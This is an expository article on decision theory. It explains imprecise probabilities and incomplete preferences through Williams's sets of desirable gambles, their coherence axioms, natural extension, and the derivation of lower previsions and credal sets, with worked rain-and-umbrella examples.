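# Desirability as a foundation for rational choice with imprecise beliefs and incomplete preferences

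## Expected utility and the assumptions it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will bring about. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The standard theory, expected utility theory, describes the agent using numerical probabilities, which measure how likely it thinks things are, and numerical utilities, which measure how much it wants them. The agent should choose the option with the highest average utility, where each possible outcome is weighted by its probability.

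Theories of desirability start instead from the uncertain rewards an agent would accept, and derive probabilities, utilities and preferences from them as far as possible. In such a theory, an agent may have no exact probability for an event and may be unable to rank two options. The assumptions of the standard theory rule out both.

Decision theorists usually lay out a choice as a table. The rows are acts, the columns are states of the world, which the agent does not control, and each cell holds the outcome of its row's act in its column's state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a walk in uncertain weather; the utilities in brackets are invented here for the arithmetic.

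| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Walk without umbrella | very comfortable stroll (10) | miserable wet stroll (0) |
| Walk with umbrella | comfortable stroll (7) | comfortable stroll (7) |

Suppose the walker gives rain a probability of 0.4. Going without the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Taking it has a utility of 7 in any weather, so its expected utility is also 7, and she should take it. If her probability of rain were below 0.3, she should leave it behind. In general, the expected utility of an act f is the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × u(f(s)), where P(s) is the probability of state s and u(f(s)) is the utility of the outcome of f in that state.

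### What the representation theorems prove

People do not find numbers such as 7 or 0.4 by introspection, so using them needs a justification. The classical one derives the numbers from preferences. Suppose someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, and 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, and only the relative distances are meaningful.

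This procedure assumes that she values lotteries by their expected utility. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that this assumption follows from simpler ones. If an agent's preferences among lotteries with known chances satisfy four axioms, then there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from its zero and unit. The converse also holds. The agent's preferences can fit this description even if she never calculates an expected utility.

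In 1954, Leonard Savage dropped the assumption of known chances and derived probabilities, as well as utilities, from preferences. His acts assign an outcome to each state, as in the umbrella table. An agent that would rather stake a prize on heads than the same prize on tails evidently thinks heads more likely. Savage gave six axioms under which such comparisons fix a single probability function, along with a utility function that is again unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The result requires strong assumptions. The agent must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that yields a miserable wet stroll in dry weather, and the states must divide so finely that some events have arbitrarily small probabilities.

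In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann proposed a framework that uses both known and unknown probabilities. Their acts, called horse lotteries, assign a lottery over prizes to each state of the world. The state is like the result of a horse race whose odds nobody knows, while the lottery has known chances, like a roulette wheel. Because an agent can mix two such acts state by state, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed lotteries, the proof is far simpler than Savage's. Like his, it yields one probability function over states and one utility function over prizes. Most later work on incomplete preferences builds on this framework.

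The three theorems differ in their details but share a core of four requirements:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent finds one at least as good as the other. If that holds in both directions, it is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a lottery that gives A with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives B with that probability and C otherwise. What the two lotteries share makes no difference.
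- The Archimedean axiom: if A is better than B and B better than C, then A with a small enough chance of C mixed in is still better than B, and C with a small enough chance of A mixed in is still worse than B.

Each axiom has critics. Some philosophers argue against transitivity on the grounds that different features matter in different comparisons, so that speed decides between two cars and safety between another two. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument, in which an agent with cyclical preferences makes a series of trades, pays for one of them, and ends up with what it had at the start, minus the payment. Independence conflicts with the choices many people make in a problem that Maurice Allais devised. The Archimedean axiom implies that some small enough risk of death is worth running for ten dollars. Many people deny this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy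 points out that the same people would cross a street, which carries a small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

### Why completeness is the contested axiom

Transitivity, independence and the Archimedean axiom restrict how an agent may combine the preferences it has. Completeness instead requires the agent to have a preference between every two options. This is hard to justify as a demand of consistency, because an agent that has never compared two options has not contradicted itself.

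Some comparisons also seem to have no answer, such as whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern already doubted that a person can always decide, and Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to their theory that does not assume this. He considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as an ideal.

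Missing preferences can come from unsettled values, as with literacy and long life, or from thin evidence. For example, suppose someone has tossed one coin a hundred times and got heads about half the time, while nobody has ever tossed a second coin or knows how it is weighted. An agent with a single probability function will probably assign heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins, because the record supports that figure for the tested coin and nothing favours either side of the untested one. Yet the two states of belief clearly differ. The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes the balance of the evidence, which is even for both coins, from its weight, which is substantial only for the tested coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) represents belief in heads by the single value 0.5 for the tested coin and by the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the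 untested one.

Defenders of single probabilities reply that the two beliefs differ in how they respond to new evidence. Suppose the agent starts by considering every possible bias equally likely. If the unseen coin is tossed once and lands heads, the agent's probability of heads on the next toss rises from 1/2 to 2/3. For a coin that has already shown 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head raises that probability only from 1/2 to 52/103, or about 0.505. So a single probability function does reflect the weight of evidence, and to that extent the reply succeeds.

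However, it leaves two things unexplained. Many people would rather bet on the tested coin, and a theory that values both bets at 0.5 cannot explain that preference (Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn problem raises the same difficulty more sharply). A defender may answer that the preference is a mistake. The second gap seems harder to close. If one side of a bet has expected value e, the other has expected value −e, so at least one side is not negative. An agent with exact probabilities must therefore find at least one side of every bet acceptable, at any odds, on any subject, and cannot decline to take a position. In Adam Elga's example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. It is strange to require the agent to have exact odds that the next object is toothpaste, because no symmetry like that between heads and tails suggests even a default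 answer.

Economists who identify preference with choice have a quicker way to defend completeness. An agent faced with two options will end up with one of them, and on this view it weakly prefers the one it takes. Completeness then holds automatically, and no one could observe that two options are incomparable.

The small-improvement test distinguishes indifference from an inability to compare options. Suppose an agent has no preference between $40 for certain and a ticket that pays $100 if an unseen coin lands heads. If the agent is indifferent, raising the sure amount to $41 should make it prefer the sure payment. If it still has no preference, it was unable to compare the original options. The philosopher Mark Kaplan explains that an indifferent agent has judged the options equally good, while an undecided agent has not reached a judgement about how they compare.

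An agent that takes the ticket over $41 may simply prefer the ticket. To check, an observer can improve the ticket as well. An undecided agent might, on another occasion, take $40 over the ticket with a dollar added to it. No complete and transitive ranking that favours more money over less allows both choices, because it would have to place $40 at least as high as the improved ticket, the improved ticket above the plain one, the plain ticket at least as high as $41, and $41 above $40. This test works only if the agent's tastes and beliefs stayed the same between the two occasions, which an observer cannot always verify.

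Much of expected utility theory still holds without completeness, but with sets of probability and utility functions in place of single ones. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that an agent be able to fill the gaps in its preferences without violating the other axioms. Each way of filling them yields a probability function and a utility function, and all these pairs together represent the incomplete preferences. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved a version of this result for lotteries with known chances. Under the remaining standard axioms and a technical condition on the space of prizes, a set of utility functions represents the agent's preferences, and the agent prefers one lottery to another when every function in the set gives it a higher expected utility.

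### From one price to two

A separate line of work reached similar sets through betting prices. Its basic object is the gamble, a bounded function that assigns a gain or loss to each possible state of the world. The gains and losses are on a linear utility scale, which means that twice the amount is worth twice as much to the agent. Money behaves roughly like this when the stakes are small.

Bruno de Finetti defined an agent's expectation of a gamble as its fair price, the price at which the agent would either buy or sell the gamble. He required only that an agent's prices for different gambles be consistent. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if a coin lands heads and another pays 1 if it lands tails. An agent that prices each ticket at 0.6 will pay 1.2 for the pair and collect 1, losing 0.2 however the coin lands. If it prices each at 0.4, it will sell the pair for 0.8 and owe 1. Only prices that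 add up to 1 avoid a certain loss, and the rules of probability follow from requiring agents to avoid such losses.

Fair prices bring back completeness, though. An agent with a fair price of 0.5 will buy at any lower price and sell at any higher one, so it has a position at every price. The statistician Cedric Smith suggested in 1961 that de Finetti's approach could cover probabilities that are not exactly specified, and Peter Williams later gave axioms for the idea. In their approach, an agent has two prices for each gamble. The lower prevision is the highest price at which it is committed to buy, and the upper prevision is the lowest at which it is committed to sell. For a ticket on the tested coin, both are 0.5. If the agent knows only that a coin lands heads between 40 and 70 per cent of the time, it buys below 0.4, sells above 0.7 and does neither in between. For the unseen coin, the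 lower prevision is 0 and the upper is 1, so the agent neither buys nor sells at any price in between.

The same information can be represented by a credal set, a set of probability functions that jointly represent an agent's indeterminate beliefs. The set is like a committee whose members each hold an exact opinion, and the agent believes only what they all agree on. Isaac Levi, who introduced the term, insisted that the belief itself may be indeterminate, rather than one true opinion that the agent could identify with more introspection.

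A conclusion is robust if it holds under every probability and utility consistent with the agent's judgements. Suppose the walker can say only that the probability of rain lies between 0.35 and 0.6. Going without the umbrella is then worth between 4 and 6.5, less than the 7 for taking it, so the advice to take it is robust. It is still robust if she can say only that the value of the comfortable stroll lies between 6.6 and 8. But if her probabilities run from 0.2 to 0.5, going without is worth between 5 and 8, and her judgements no longer determine whether she should take the umbrella.

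### Acceptance before preference

Williams's axioms start from the gambles an agent would accept, which are more basic than prices. To accept a gamble is to commit to taking its gain or loss whatever state occurs, and a gamble the agent would accept is called desirable. A few axioms of rationality determine which sets of desirable gambles are coherent, and from such a set one can derive the agent's buying and selling prices and its credal set. De Finetti's exact probabilities are the special case in which the agent's judgements are complete.

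Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, argue that all of decision theory should be founded on judgements of desirability rather than on preference. Part of their case is that attempts to extend Anscombe and Aumann's axioms to incomplete preferences have relied on different Archimedean conditions and run into technical problems when there are infinitely many states. They also show that if an agent has a worst possible outcome, its incomplete preferences among horse lotteries carry the same information as a suitable set of desirable gambles. Such a set can also express distinctions that sets of probabilities miss. However, the original theory of desirability assumed a linear utility scale with exact utilities, which is a strong assumption about what the agent wants. Zaffalon and Miranda relax it by letting gambles pay out in several kinds of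 prize at once, though only for a finite number of prizes.

In Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory, which competes with Savage's, "desirability" has a different technical meaning. It is a number that measures how good it would be for a proposition, such as "it will rain tomorrow", to be true. Every proposition the agent considers possible has some degree of desirability in this sense. Desirability in Williams's sense has no degrees, because the agent has either committed itself to accepting a gamble or has not.

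## Desirable gambles and their axioms

Williams's notion of a desirable gamble grew out of a change that Cedric Smith made to de Finetti's betting scheme in 1961. Smith proposed to measure the strength of a person's beliefs by the odds at which they would bet, and he allowed the resulting probabilities to lie in intervals. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, explain that Smith's bettor compares each bet with the status quo, in which no money changes hands, and may decline to bet. She has to say whether she would take a bet but no longer has to say what it is worth.

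Replying to Smith in 1962, de Finetti and Savage admitted that nobody really accepts every bet that the theory of fair prices demands, but they thought a range of indecision showed only that the bettor had not yet thought the question through. Smith later wrote, in *The Analogy between Decision and Inference* (1977), that he had relaxed Savage's assumptions without greatly changing the results.

Williams made the larger break, from prices to accepted gambles, in a 1975 technical report. Miranda and Zaffalon (2010), in *Notes on desirability and conditional lower previsions*, trace the idea to Smith but credit Williams with formalising it and with all its main modern features. De Finetti read the report but, as Williams recalled in a 2006 interview, found it too closely connected to "formal logic" for his liking. No journal published it until 2007.

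According to Zaffalon and Miranda, the report went largely unnoticed until the statistician Peter Walley built his theory of imprecise probability on it in a 1991 book. In *Imprecise probability trees*, De Cooman and Hermans (2008) note that Williams had already suggested axioms like the four below, and that Walley added a fifth, conglomerability. This axiom requires a gamble to be desirable if it is desirable given every cell of a partition, and it adds to the other four only when the partition has infinitely many cells. In *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, Walley (1999) ordered eight mathematical models of uncertainty by generality. He ranked sets of desirable gambles as more general than sets of probability measures, and less general only than partial preference orderings.

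### The four axioms

A gamble is positive if it never loses and gains in at least one state, and negative if it never gains and loses in at least one. The zero gamble pays nothing in any state. To add two gambles, one adds their payoffs state by state, and to multiply a gamble by a number, one multiplies every payoff. Zaffalon and Miranda, in *Desirability foundations of robust rational decision making*, call a set R of gambles coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

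- D1, accepting partial gains: R contains every positive gamble.
- D2, avoiding null gain: R does not contain the zero gamble.
- D3, additivity: if R contains f and g, it contains f + g.
- D4, positive homogeneity: if R contains f, it contains λf for every number λ > 0.

A coherent set therefore contains no negative gamble. If f is negative, then −f is positive and belongs to the set by D1. If f also belonged to the set, so would their sum by D3, but that sum is zero, which D2 excludes. For the same reason, an agent with a coherent set never accepts both f and −f. But the axioms do not require the agent to accept one of the two, so its preferences can be incomplete.

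With two states, one can draw each gamble as a point in the plane, with its payoff in the first state on the horizontal axis and in the second on the vertical. A coherent set is then a wedge with its tip at the origin, excluding the origin. An agent with no opinion about the states accepts only the positive gambles, which fill a wedge of 90 degrees. An agent that accepts either the gamble or its negative, for every nonzero gamble, has a wedge of 180 degrees, the widest that the axioms allow.

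### Acceptance as a kind of deduction

An agent will rarely list a whole coherent set. It examines some gambles, accepts a set K of them, and then has to work out what else it has committed itself to. Zaffalon and Miranda treat this as deduction. The gambles in K are the premises. The positive gambles play the part of tautologies, because the agent should accept them whatever it believes. The rules of inference are D3 and D4, which together let the agent multiply accepted gambles by any positive numbers and add up the results. The natural extension of K contains everything the agent can reach in this way:

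E(K) = { λ₁f₁ + … + λᵣfᵣ : r ≥ 1, each λⱼ > 0, each fⱼ in K or positive }

K avoids partial loss if E(K) does not contain the zero gamble. Avoiding partial loss is the counterpart of consistency in logic. If K avoids partial loss, E(K) is the smallest coherent set that contains K, so the agent takes on no commitments beyond those that the axioms require.

An agent can also avoid partial loss and still overlook an implication. Suppose it has examined only the gambles in some set Q. Then K is coherent relative to Q if K avoids partial loss and contains every gamble in Q that follows from it. Logicians call a set of sentences with the corresponding properties a theory. When Q contains all gambles, this definition is equivalent to axioms D1–D4.

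Casanova Flores (2023), in *Rationality and desirability*, points out that natural extension, like classical logical consequence, is a closure operator: it keeps its premises, adding premises never removes a conclusion, and applying it a second time adds nothing. She also notes that every coherent set is the intersection of the complete coherent sets that contain it, just as a logical theory is the intersection of its complete extensions. Gillett, Scherl and Shafer (2006) built a formal logic, with a complete inference procedure, whose sentences assert that gambles are acceptable.

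### An example with rain

Take two states, rain and dry, and write each gamble as a pair of payoffs in that order. The agent accepts (3, −1), which risks 1 to win 3 if it rains, and (−1, 2), which risks 1 to win 2 if it stays dry. The agent must then also accept (5, −1), because it is (3, −1) plus the positive gamble (2, 0).

Every gamble (x, y) equals a(3, −1) + b(−1, 2) for exactly one pair of coefficients, a = (2x + y)/5 and b = (x + 3y)/5. Both coefficients are greater than zero for a positive gamble, so the two bets already generate all the positive gambles. The natural extension therefore consists of all non-zero gambles for which neither 2x + y nor x + 3y is negative. These are the non-zero gambles whose expected value is not negative whether the probability of rain is 2/3 or 1/4. In the plane they fill a wedge of 135 degrees.

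| Gamble (rain, dry) | 2x + y | x + 3y | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −1) | 9 | 2 | yes |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | no |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 | no |
| (−4, 1) | −7 | −1 | no, but its opposite (4, −1) does |

The gambles (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are the two sides of an even-money bet on rain. The axioms don't require the agent to find either one desirable, so the agent may decline both.

Now suppose the agent also accepts (−4, 1), which loses 4 if it rains and wins 1 if it stays dry. Someone confident of dry weather might well take this bet, but it conflicts with (3, −1). Five times (3, −1) plus four times (−4, 1) is (15 − 16, −5 + 4) = (−1, −1), a loss of 1 in any weather. Even one of each adds up to (−1, 0), which loses 1 if it rains and wins nothing if it stays dry. The axioms imply that the agent must give up one of the bets, but they do not determine which.

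Once (−1, −1) is in the natural extension, so is every other gamble, because any gamble equals a large enough multiple of (−1, −1) plus a positive gamble. Similarly, a contradiction in classical logic entails every statement. The parallel is imperfect, because if K contains only the zero gamble, it fails the consistency test, yet its natural extension contains only zero and the positive gambles. Casanova Flores handles such cases with a second operator that returns the set of all gambles whenever K fails the test.

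With more states and more bets, the question of what follows becomes a linear programme, a problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, usually while making some quantity as large as possible. Suppose there are finitely many states and the agent has accepted f₁, …, fₘ. A non-zero gamble h belongs to the natural extension exactly when there are numbers λ₁, …, λₘ, none of them negative, such that in every state ω

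λ₁f₁(ω) + … + λₘfₘ(ω) ≤ h(ω).

If such numbers exist, h pays at least as much in every state as a combination of bets the agent already accepts. We only need to check whether the inequalities have a solution, not maximise anything. For (1, −1) in the example, the inequalities are 3λ₁ − λ₂ ≤ 1 and −λ₁ + 2λ₂ ≤ −1. The second requires λ₁ to be at least 1 + 2λ₂, which makes 3λ₁ − λ₂ at least 3, so the first fails and there is no solution.

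A second programme tests whether the accepted gambles are consistent. They fail to avoid partial loss exactly when some weighted average of them, with non-negative weights λ₁, …, λₘ that add up to 1, pays zero or less in every state. For example, (3, −1) and (−4, 1) fail the test together, because half of each adds up to (−½, 0).

The definitions also apply when there are infinitely many states, but then there is one inequality for each state. Sometimes one can group the states. In an example from Casanova Flores, a detective bets on a murderer's height, winning 1 if it is at least 1.7 metres and losing 1 otherwise. Every height between 1.5 and 2 metres is a state, but two groups are enough for this bet.

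### Paying in chances of a prize

D3 and D4 do not hold when rewards are in money. A person may risk one pound to win three but refuse to risk a million to win three million. Zaffalon and Miranda follow Walley's book in justifying the axioms with a different unit of reward, which they call probability currency.

The agent starts with a 1/2 chance of winning some prize. It accepts some gambles from a list, and its chance of winning changes by their sum multiplied by a small number ε. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the gambles on offer are (3, −1) and (−1, 2), where the first number applies if it rains and the second if it stays dry. If the agent accepts only the first gamble, its chance of winning becomes 0.53 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. If it accepts both, its chance becomes 0.52 if it rains and 0.51 if it stays dry. In the full version there are several prizes, with a separate lottery for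 each prize in each state.

This unit is linear if the agent values known chances as expected utility theory prescribes. A chance p of the prize is then worth p times as much as the prize, so raising the chance by 0.02 is worth twice as much as raising it by 0.01, however much the agent wants the prize. The method uses the agent's attitude to known chances to measure its attitude to the weather, whose chances it does not know.

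D1 assumes only that the agent wants the prize, since a positive gamble never lowers the agent's chance of winning and raises it in some state. The commitment to accept such gambles is harder to justify when the agent is certain that there will be no rain, because the gamble (1, 0) then seems to be worth nothing. In 1955 the philosopher Abner Shimony assumed that a rational agent accepts such gambles and concluded that every possible event must have a probability above zero. Zaffalon and Miranda accept his assumption but not his conclusion. In their theory an agent can accept (1, 0) as a gift while refusing to pay any price for it, however small, so the probability of rain can be zero.

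The argument for D4 compares two deals. In the first, the agent gets (3, −1) outright. In the second, it gets (3, −1) if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Since tails changes nothing, the agent should want the second deal if and only if it wants (3, −1) once the coin has landed heads. The coin is independent of the weather, so this is the same as wanting (3, −1) outright. The coin also halves every change in the chance of winning, which makes the second deal equivalent to (1.5, −0.5). The agent should therefore want (3, −1) if and only if it wants (1.5, −0.5). Replacing the coin with a device that has a different known chance gives every other factor below 1, and reversing the comparison gives the factors above 1.

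For D3, suppose the agent finds both (3, −1) and (−1, 2) desirable, and a fair coin decides which one it gets. It likes the gamble it gets either way, so it should like the deal as a whole. The deal is worth (1, 0.5) on average in probability currency. By D4, the agent can double this to get (2, 1), which is the sum of the two gambles.

Both arguments assume that only the total chance of winning matters, not the number of stages involved. They also assume that an agent who likes a deal whichever way the coin lands likes it before the toss. Somebody who dislikes suspense could deny the first assumption. People who choose as Allais found do not value known chances linearly, and many of them give extra weight to certainty. Zaffalon and Miranda choose ε small enough to keep the chance of winning well away from 0 and 1, where certainty would distort the agent's judgement. A small ε also helps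 because, if the value of a chance follows a smooth curve, the curve is nearly straight over steps of one or two percentage points. The axioms are therefore approximately true even of many agents who violate expected utility theory over larger steps.

The small ε also removes the worry about high stakes. D4 commits an agent that accepts (3, −1) to accepting (3 million, −1 million). But the organisers choose ε after listing the gambles, and they make it smaller if the payoffs are larger, so even a gamble with payoffs in the millions changes the chance of winning by only a few percentage points.

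### Taking two bets together

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected to adding up people's bets to show that they are irrational. A person may want each of two bets on its own but not want both together. Someone who has already taken (3, −1) five times can turn down a later offer of (−4, 1) and avoid the sure loss.

The objection is correct for money. Suppose a tenant has 150 pounds and owes 100 in rent tomorrow. She can afford to lose 50 pounds once but not twice, so she may reasonably accept either of two bets that each risk 50 pounds but refuse to take both. She would have no such reason to refuse if the bets were in probability currency, because there is no threshold like the rent, and winning a little more chance from one gamble does not change the value of a little more chance from another.

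The argument for D3 also avoids assuming what Schick denies. It starts from a coin toss that gives the agent one of the two gambles, never both. A critic must therefore reject one of the assumptions about the coin or the linear value of chances. Some later theories weaken D3 or D4 to accommodate this position, but it is more specific than the claim that packages may differ in value from their parts.

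Incompleteness also helps here. Finding a gamble desirable means committing to it unconditionally. An agent that would take a bet only if it held no others has not made that commitment, so it can leave the bet out of its set of desirable gambles. An agent with fair prices cannot do this, because it must accept one side of almost every bet. But an agent that leaves bets out has fewer commitments, so less follows from them.

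These replies do not show that an incoherent agent will lose money, since it might notice the conflict in time. The possible loss is better understood as evidence that the agent's commitments conflict. Walley likewise describes coherence as a normative requirement of consistency.

De Finetti and Savage raised the opposite problem, in which a bettor loses by failing to combine bets. In their example, retold by Vicig and Seidenfeld, an agent may buy any of 200 tickets. A hundred of them cost 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 euros, and each pays 100 euros if an event A occurs. The other hundred have the same prices and pay the same amount if A does not occur. An agent whose probability for A is exactly 0.63 buys the first 63 tickets on A and the first 37 against it. It gains 3,581 euros if A occurs and 981 if it does not. An agent with lower and upper probabilities of 0.53 and 0.73 that judges each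 ticket separately buys only the first 53 on A and the first 27 against it. It gains 3,491 or 891 euros, which is 90 less in either case. De Finetti and Savage concluded that a bettor with an interval would do better to use the midpoint.

Vicig and Seidenfeld call the second agent's rule for choosing tickets myopic and reject it. The agent declined ten tickets on A, at 54 to 63 euros, and ten against it, at 28 to 37 euros. Together they cost 910 euros and pay 1,000 whatever happens. Buying all twenty is therefore a positive gamble, so D1 commits the agent to accepting the package, even though the agent is not committed to buying any of the tickets on its own. The agent misses this sure gain because it judges the tickets one at a time, and it could avoid doing so without adopting an exact probability.

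### Rewards that nobody will pay

Zaffalon and Miranda describe these lotteries as hypothetical and say that one would probably not want to run them in practice. The lotteries give the numbers in a gamble a meaning, so that the agent can judge which gambles it wants. Zaffalon and Miranda also sketch a more realistic reading, in which a gamble pays small amounts of the prize itself, such as small sums in dollars or francs.

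One may doubt whether a judgement about imaginary payments has any content, and de Finetti faced the same doubt about fair prices. In 1931 he compared his theory with experimental science, which replaces the world as we feel it with a fictitious one where every quantity has an exact value. He likewise replaced his own vague state of mind with that of a fictitious agent that can grade its beliefs exactly. He and Savage later held that a real person is committed to what she would do after adequate reflection.

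Desirability relies less on such idealisation than fair prices do. De Finetti's fictitious agent must have an exact price even where the real person has none, whereas a person using desirability names only the gambles she is sure about and may leave the rest open. Some idealisation remains, because natural extension commits her to infinitely many combinations she has never considered. If there are finitely many states and accepted gambles, she can at least check any given combination by linear programming.

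A harder problem is that the gambles an agent accepts can depend on what it wants as well as what it believes. If the prize is an umbrella, an agent may accept (3, −1) because it would want an umbrella in the rain, rather than because it thinks rain is likely. The agent can still satisfy all four axioms. To interpret its set of desirable gambles as representing only its beliefs, one must assume that the prize is worth the same in every state.

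Attitudes to loss can also look like indeterminate belief. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 1/2 but counts every loss double. It will risk 1 on rain, or on dry weather, only if it stands to win more than 2. An agent that counts gains and losses equally, but whose probability of rain is indeterminate between 1/3 and 2/3, will insist on the same odds. The two agents accept the same gambles, so these gambles can't show which agent has indeterminate beliefs. The reward process gives the judgements enough meaning to support the axioms, but treating a refusal to bet as a sign of indeterminate belief requires further assumptions about what the agent wants.

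### Why the zero gamble is left out

D2 excludes the zero gamble, even though an agent loses nothing by accepting it. Zaffalon and Miranda adopt D2 because, together with D1 and D3, it rules out negative gambles. They do not claim that accepting the zero gamble is irrational, and they acknowledge that one could instead admit it and forbid negative gambles by a separate axiom. Casanova Flores calls the choice a matter of convention.

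The two versions differ on fair bets, however. Suppose an agent thinks rain is exactly as likely as not and accepts both (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two gambles sum to zero, so the agent violates D2. Yet it is not exposed to any loss, because its natural extension consists of the gambles whose two payoffs add up to zero or more, and none of these is negative. This is a counterexample to Zaffalon and Miranda's remark that an extension containing the zero gamble must also contain a negative one. Besides excluding losses, D2 therefore prevents an agent from expressing indifference by accepting both sides of a bet.

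Zaffalon and Miranda exclude the zero gamble from the desirable gambles because they want to model strict preference. In their theory, an agent prefers f to g when it finds the difference f − g desirable. If the zero gamble were desirable, the agent would strictly prefer every gamble to itself. On this reading, an agent that finds a gamble desirable thinks it better than the status quo, which is more than being willing to take it.

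Other versions of the theory keep the weaker idea. Walley's sets of almost desirable gambles contain the zero gamble and exclude only gambles that lose at least some fixed amount in every state. An agent certain of dry weather may therefore accept (−1, 0), which can lose but cannot win. *Accept & Reject Statement-Based Uncertainty Models* (2012) treats accepting and rejecting as separate statements and requires that the agent not reject the status quo. An agent can then accept both sides of a fair bet.

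## From desirable gambles to sets of probabilities

A coherent set of desirable gambles contains no probabilities, but one can work them out from the prices it implies. To buy a gamble f at a price μ is to accept f − μ, which pays μ less than f in every state. To sell f at μ is to accept μ − f. For a coherent set R, the lower prevision L(f) and the upper prevision U(f) are the limits of these prices:

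L(f) = sup { μ : f − μ is in R }

U(f) = inf { μ : μ − f is in R }

Here "sup" means the smallest number that no buying price exceeds, and "inf" means the largest number that no selling price falls below. The agent buys f at every price below L(f). R determines whether it also buys at exactly L(f).

In the rain example, the bets (3, −1) and (−1, 2) commit the agent to every non-zero gamble (x, y) with 2x + y ≥ 0 and x + 3y ≥ 0, where x is the payoff if it rains. A ticket that pays 1 if it rains is the gamble (1, 0). Buying it at price μ gives (1 − μ, −μ), so the conditions become 2 − 3μ ≥ 0 and 1 − 4μ ≥ 0, which both hold when μ ≤ 1/4. Selling it at price μ gives (μ − 1, μ), so the conditions become 3μ − 2 ≥ 0 and 4μ − 1 ≥ 0, which both hold when μ ≥ 2/3. The ticket's lower prevision is therefore 1/4 and its upper prevision is 2/3. Since the ticket pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise,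 these are also the agent's lower and upper probabilities of rain.

Selling the rain ticket at 2/3 is the same as buying a ticket on dry weather at 1/3, so the lower prevision of the dry ticket is 1/3. The two lower previsions add up to only 7/12, although the two tickets together pay exactly 1 in any weather. Such a gap is typical of lower previsions, which Zaffalon and Miranda characterise by three conditions: L(f) is at least the worst payoff of f, multiplying a gamble by a positive number multiplies its lower prevision by the same number, and L(f + g) is at least L(f) + L(g). If the last condition always holds with equality, the lower and upper previsions coincide and are de Finetti's fair prices.

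### Why prices correspond to a set of probabilities

The credal set of R consists of all probability functions under which no gamble in R has a negative expected value. If p is the probability of rain, the gamble (3, −1) has expected value 4p − 1, which rules out every p below 1/4. The gamble (−1, 2) has expected value 2 − 3p, which rules out every p above 2/3. The remaining gambles in the natural extension rule out nothing more, because each is a combination of these two and positive gambles. The credal set is therefore the interval from 1/4 to 2/3.

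The lower prevision of a gamble is its smallest expected value over the credal set, and the upper prevision is its largest. For example, the gamble (4, 1) has expected value 1 + 3p, where p is the probability of the first outcome. If p ranges from 1/4 to 2/3 over the credal set, the agent buys the gamble at any price below 1.75 and sells it at any price above 3.

Credal sets obtained in this way are always convex, meaning that they contain every weighted average of their members. If a gamble has a non-negative expected value under two probability functions, it also has one under any weighted average of the two. The sets are also closed, meaning that they include their limits, because each accepted gamble excludes only the probability functions that give it a strictly negative expected value.

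It is less obvious that, for every gamble the agent does not accept, the credal set contains a probability function that gives it a negative expected value. This follows from the separating hyperplane theorem. With two states, a hyperplane is a line. The gamble (1, −1) lies outside the agent's 135-degree wedge, so one can draw a line through the origin with the wedge on one side and (1, −1) strictly on the other. The line corresponds to a pair of weights (v, w) such that vx + wy is never negative for a gamble (x, y) in the wedge but is negative for (1, −1). The wedge contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), so neither weight is negative, and dividing both by their sum turns them into probabilities. The weights (1, 3) work, for example, giving rain a probability of 1/4 and (1, −1) an expected value of −1/2.

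The same argument works for any finite number of states, with planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts instead of lines. Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017), in *A polarity theory for sets of desirable gambles*, use this argument to match each closed convex set of probabilities with exactly one closed cone of gambles. A version of the theorem also covers infinitely many states, but the probabilities may then be only finitely additive, meaning that the rule for adding probabilities may not hold for infinitely many events.

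With three states, each probability function can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and each accepted gamble rules out the points on one side of a straight line. According to *Errors bounds for finite approximations of coherent lower previsions* (2016), finitely many judgements always leave a convex polyhedron, which here is a polygon.

A credal set also holds more information than a list of probability intervals. Suppose the states are a, b and c, and an agent judges only that b is at least as likely as c. The probability of b can then be anything from 0 to 1, and that of c anything from 0 to 1/2. But these intervals allow a probability of 1/2 for a, 0 for b and 1/2 for c, which contradicts the judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating the interval for an event as a full description of the agent's belief.

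An agent with the vacuous set, at one extreme, accepts only the positive gambles. The lower prevision of each gamble is then its worst payoff, the upper prevision is its best, and the credal set contains every probability function. A complete set, at the other extreme, contains f or −f for every non-zero gamble f. If L(f) were less than U(f), the agent would neither buy nor sell f at a price μ strictly between them. R would then contain neither f − μ nor μ − f, so it would not be complete. An agent with a complete set therefore has a single price for every gamble and a single probability function.

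### The border of the cone

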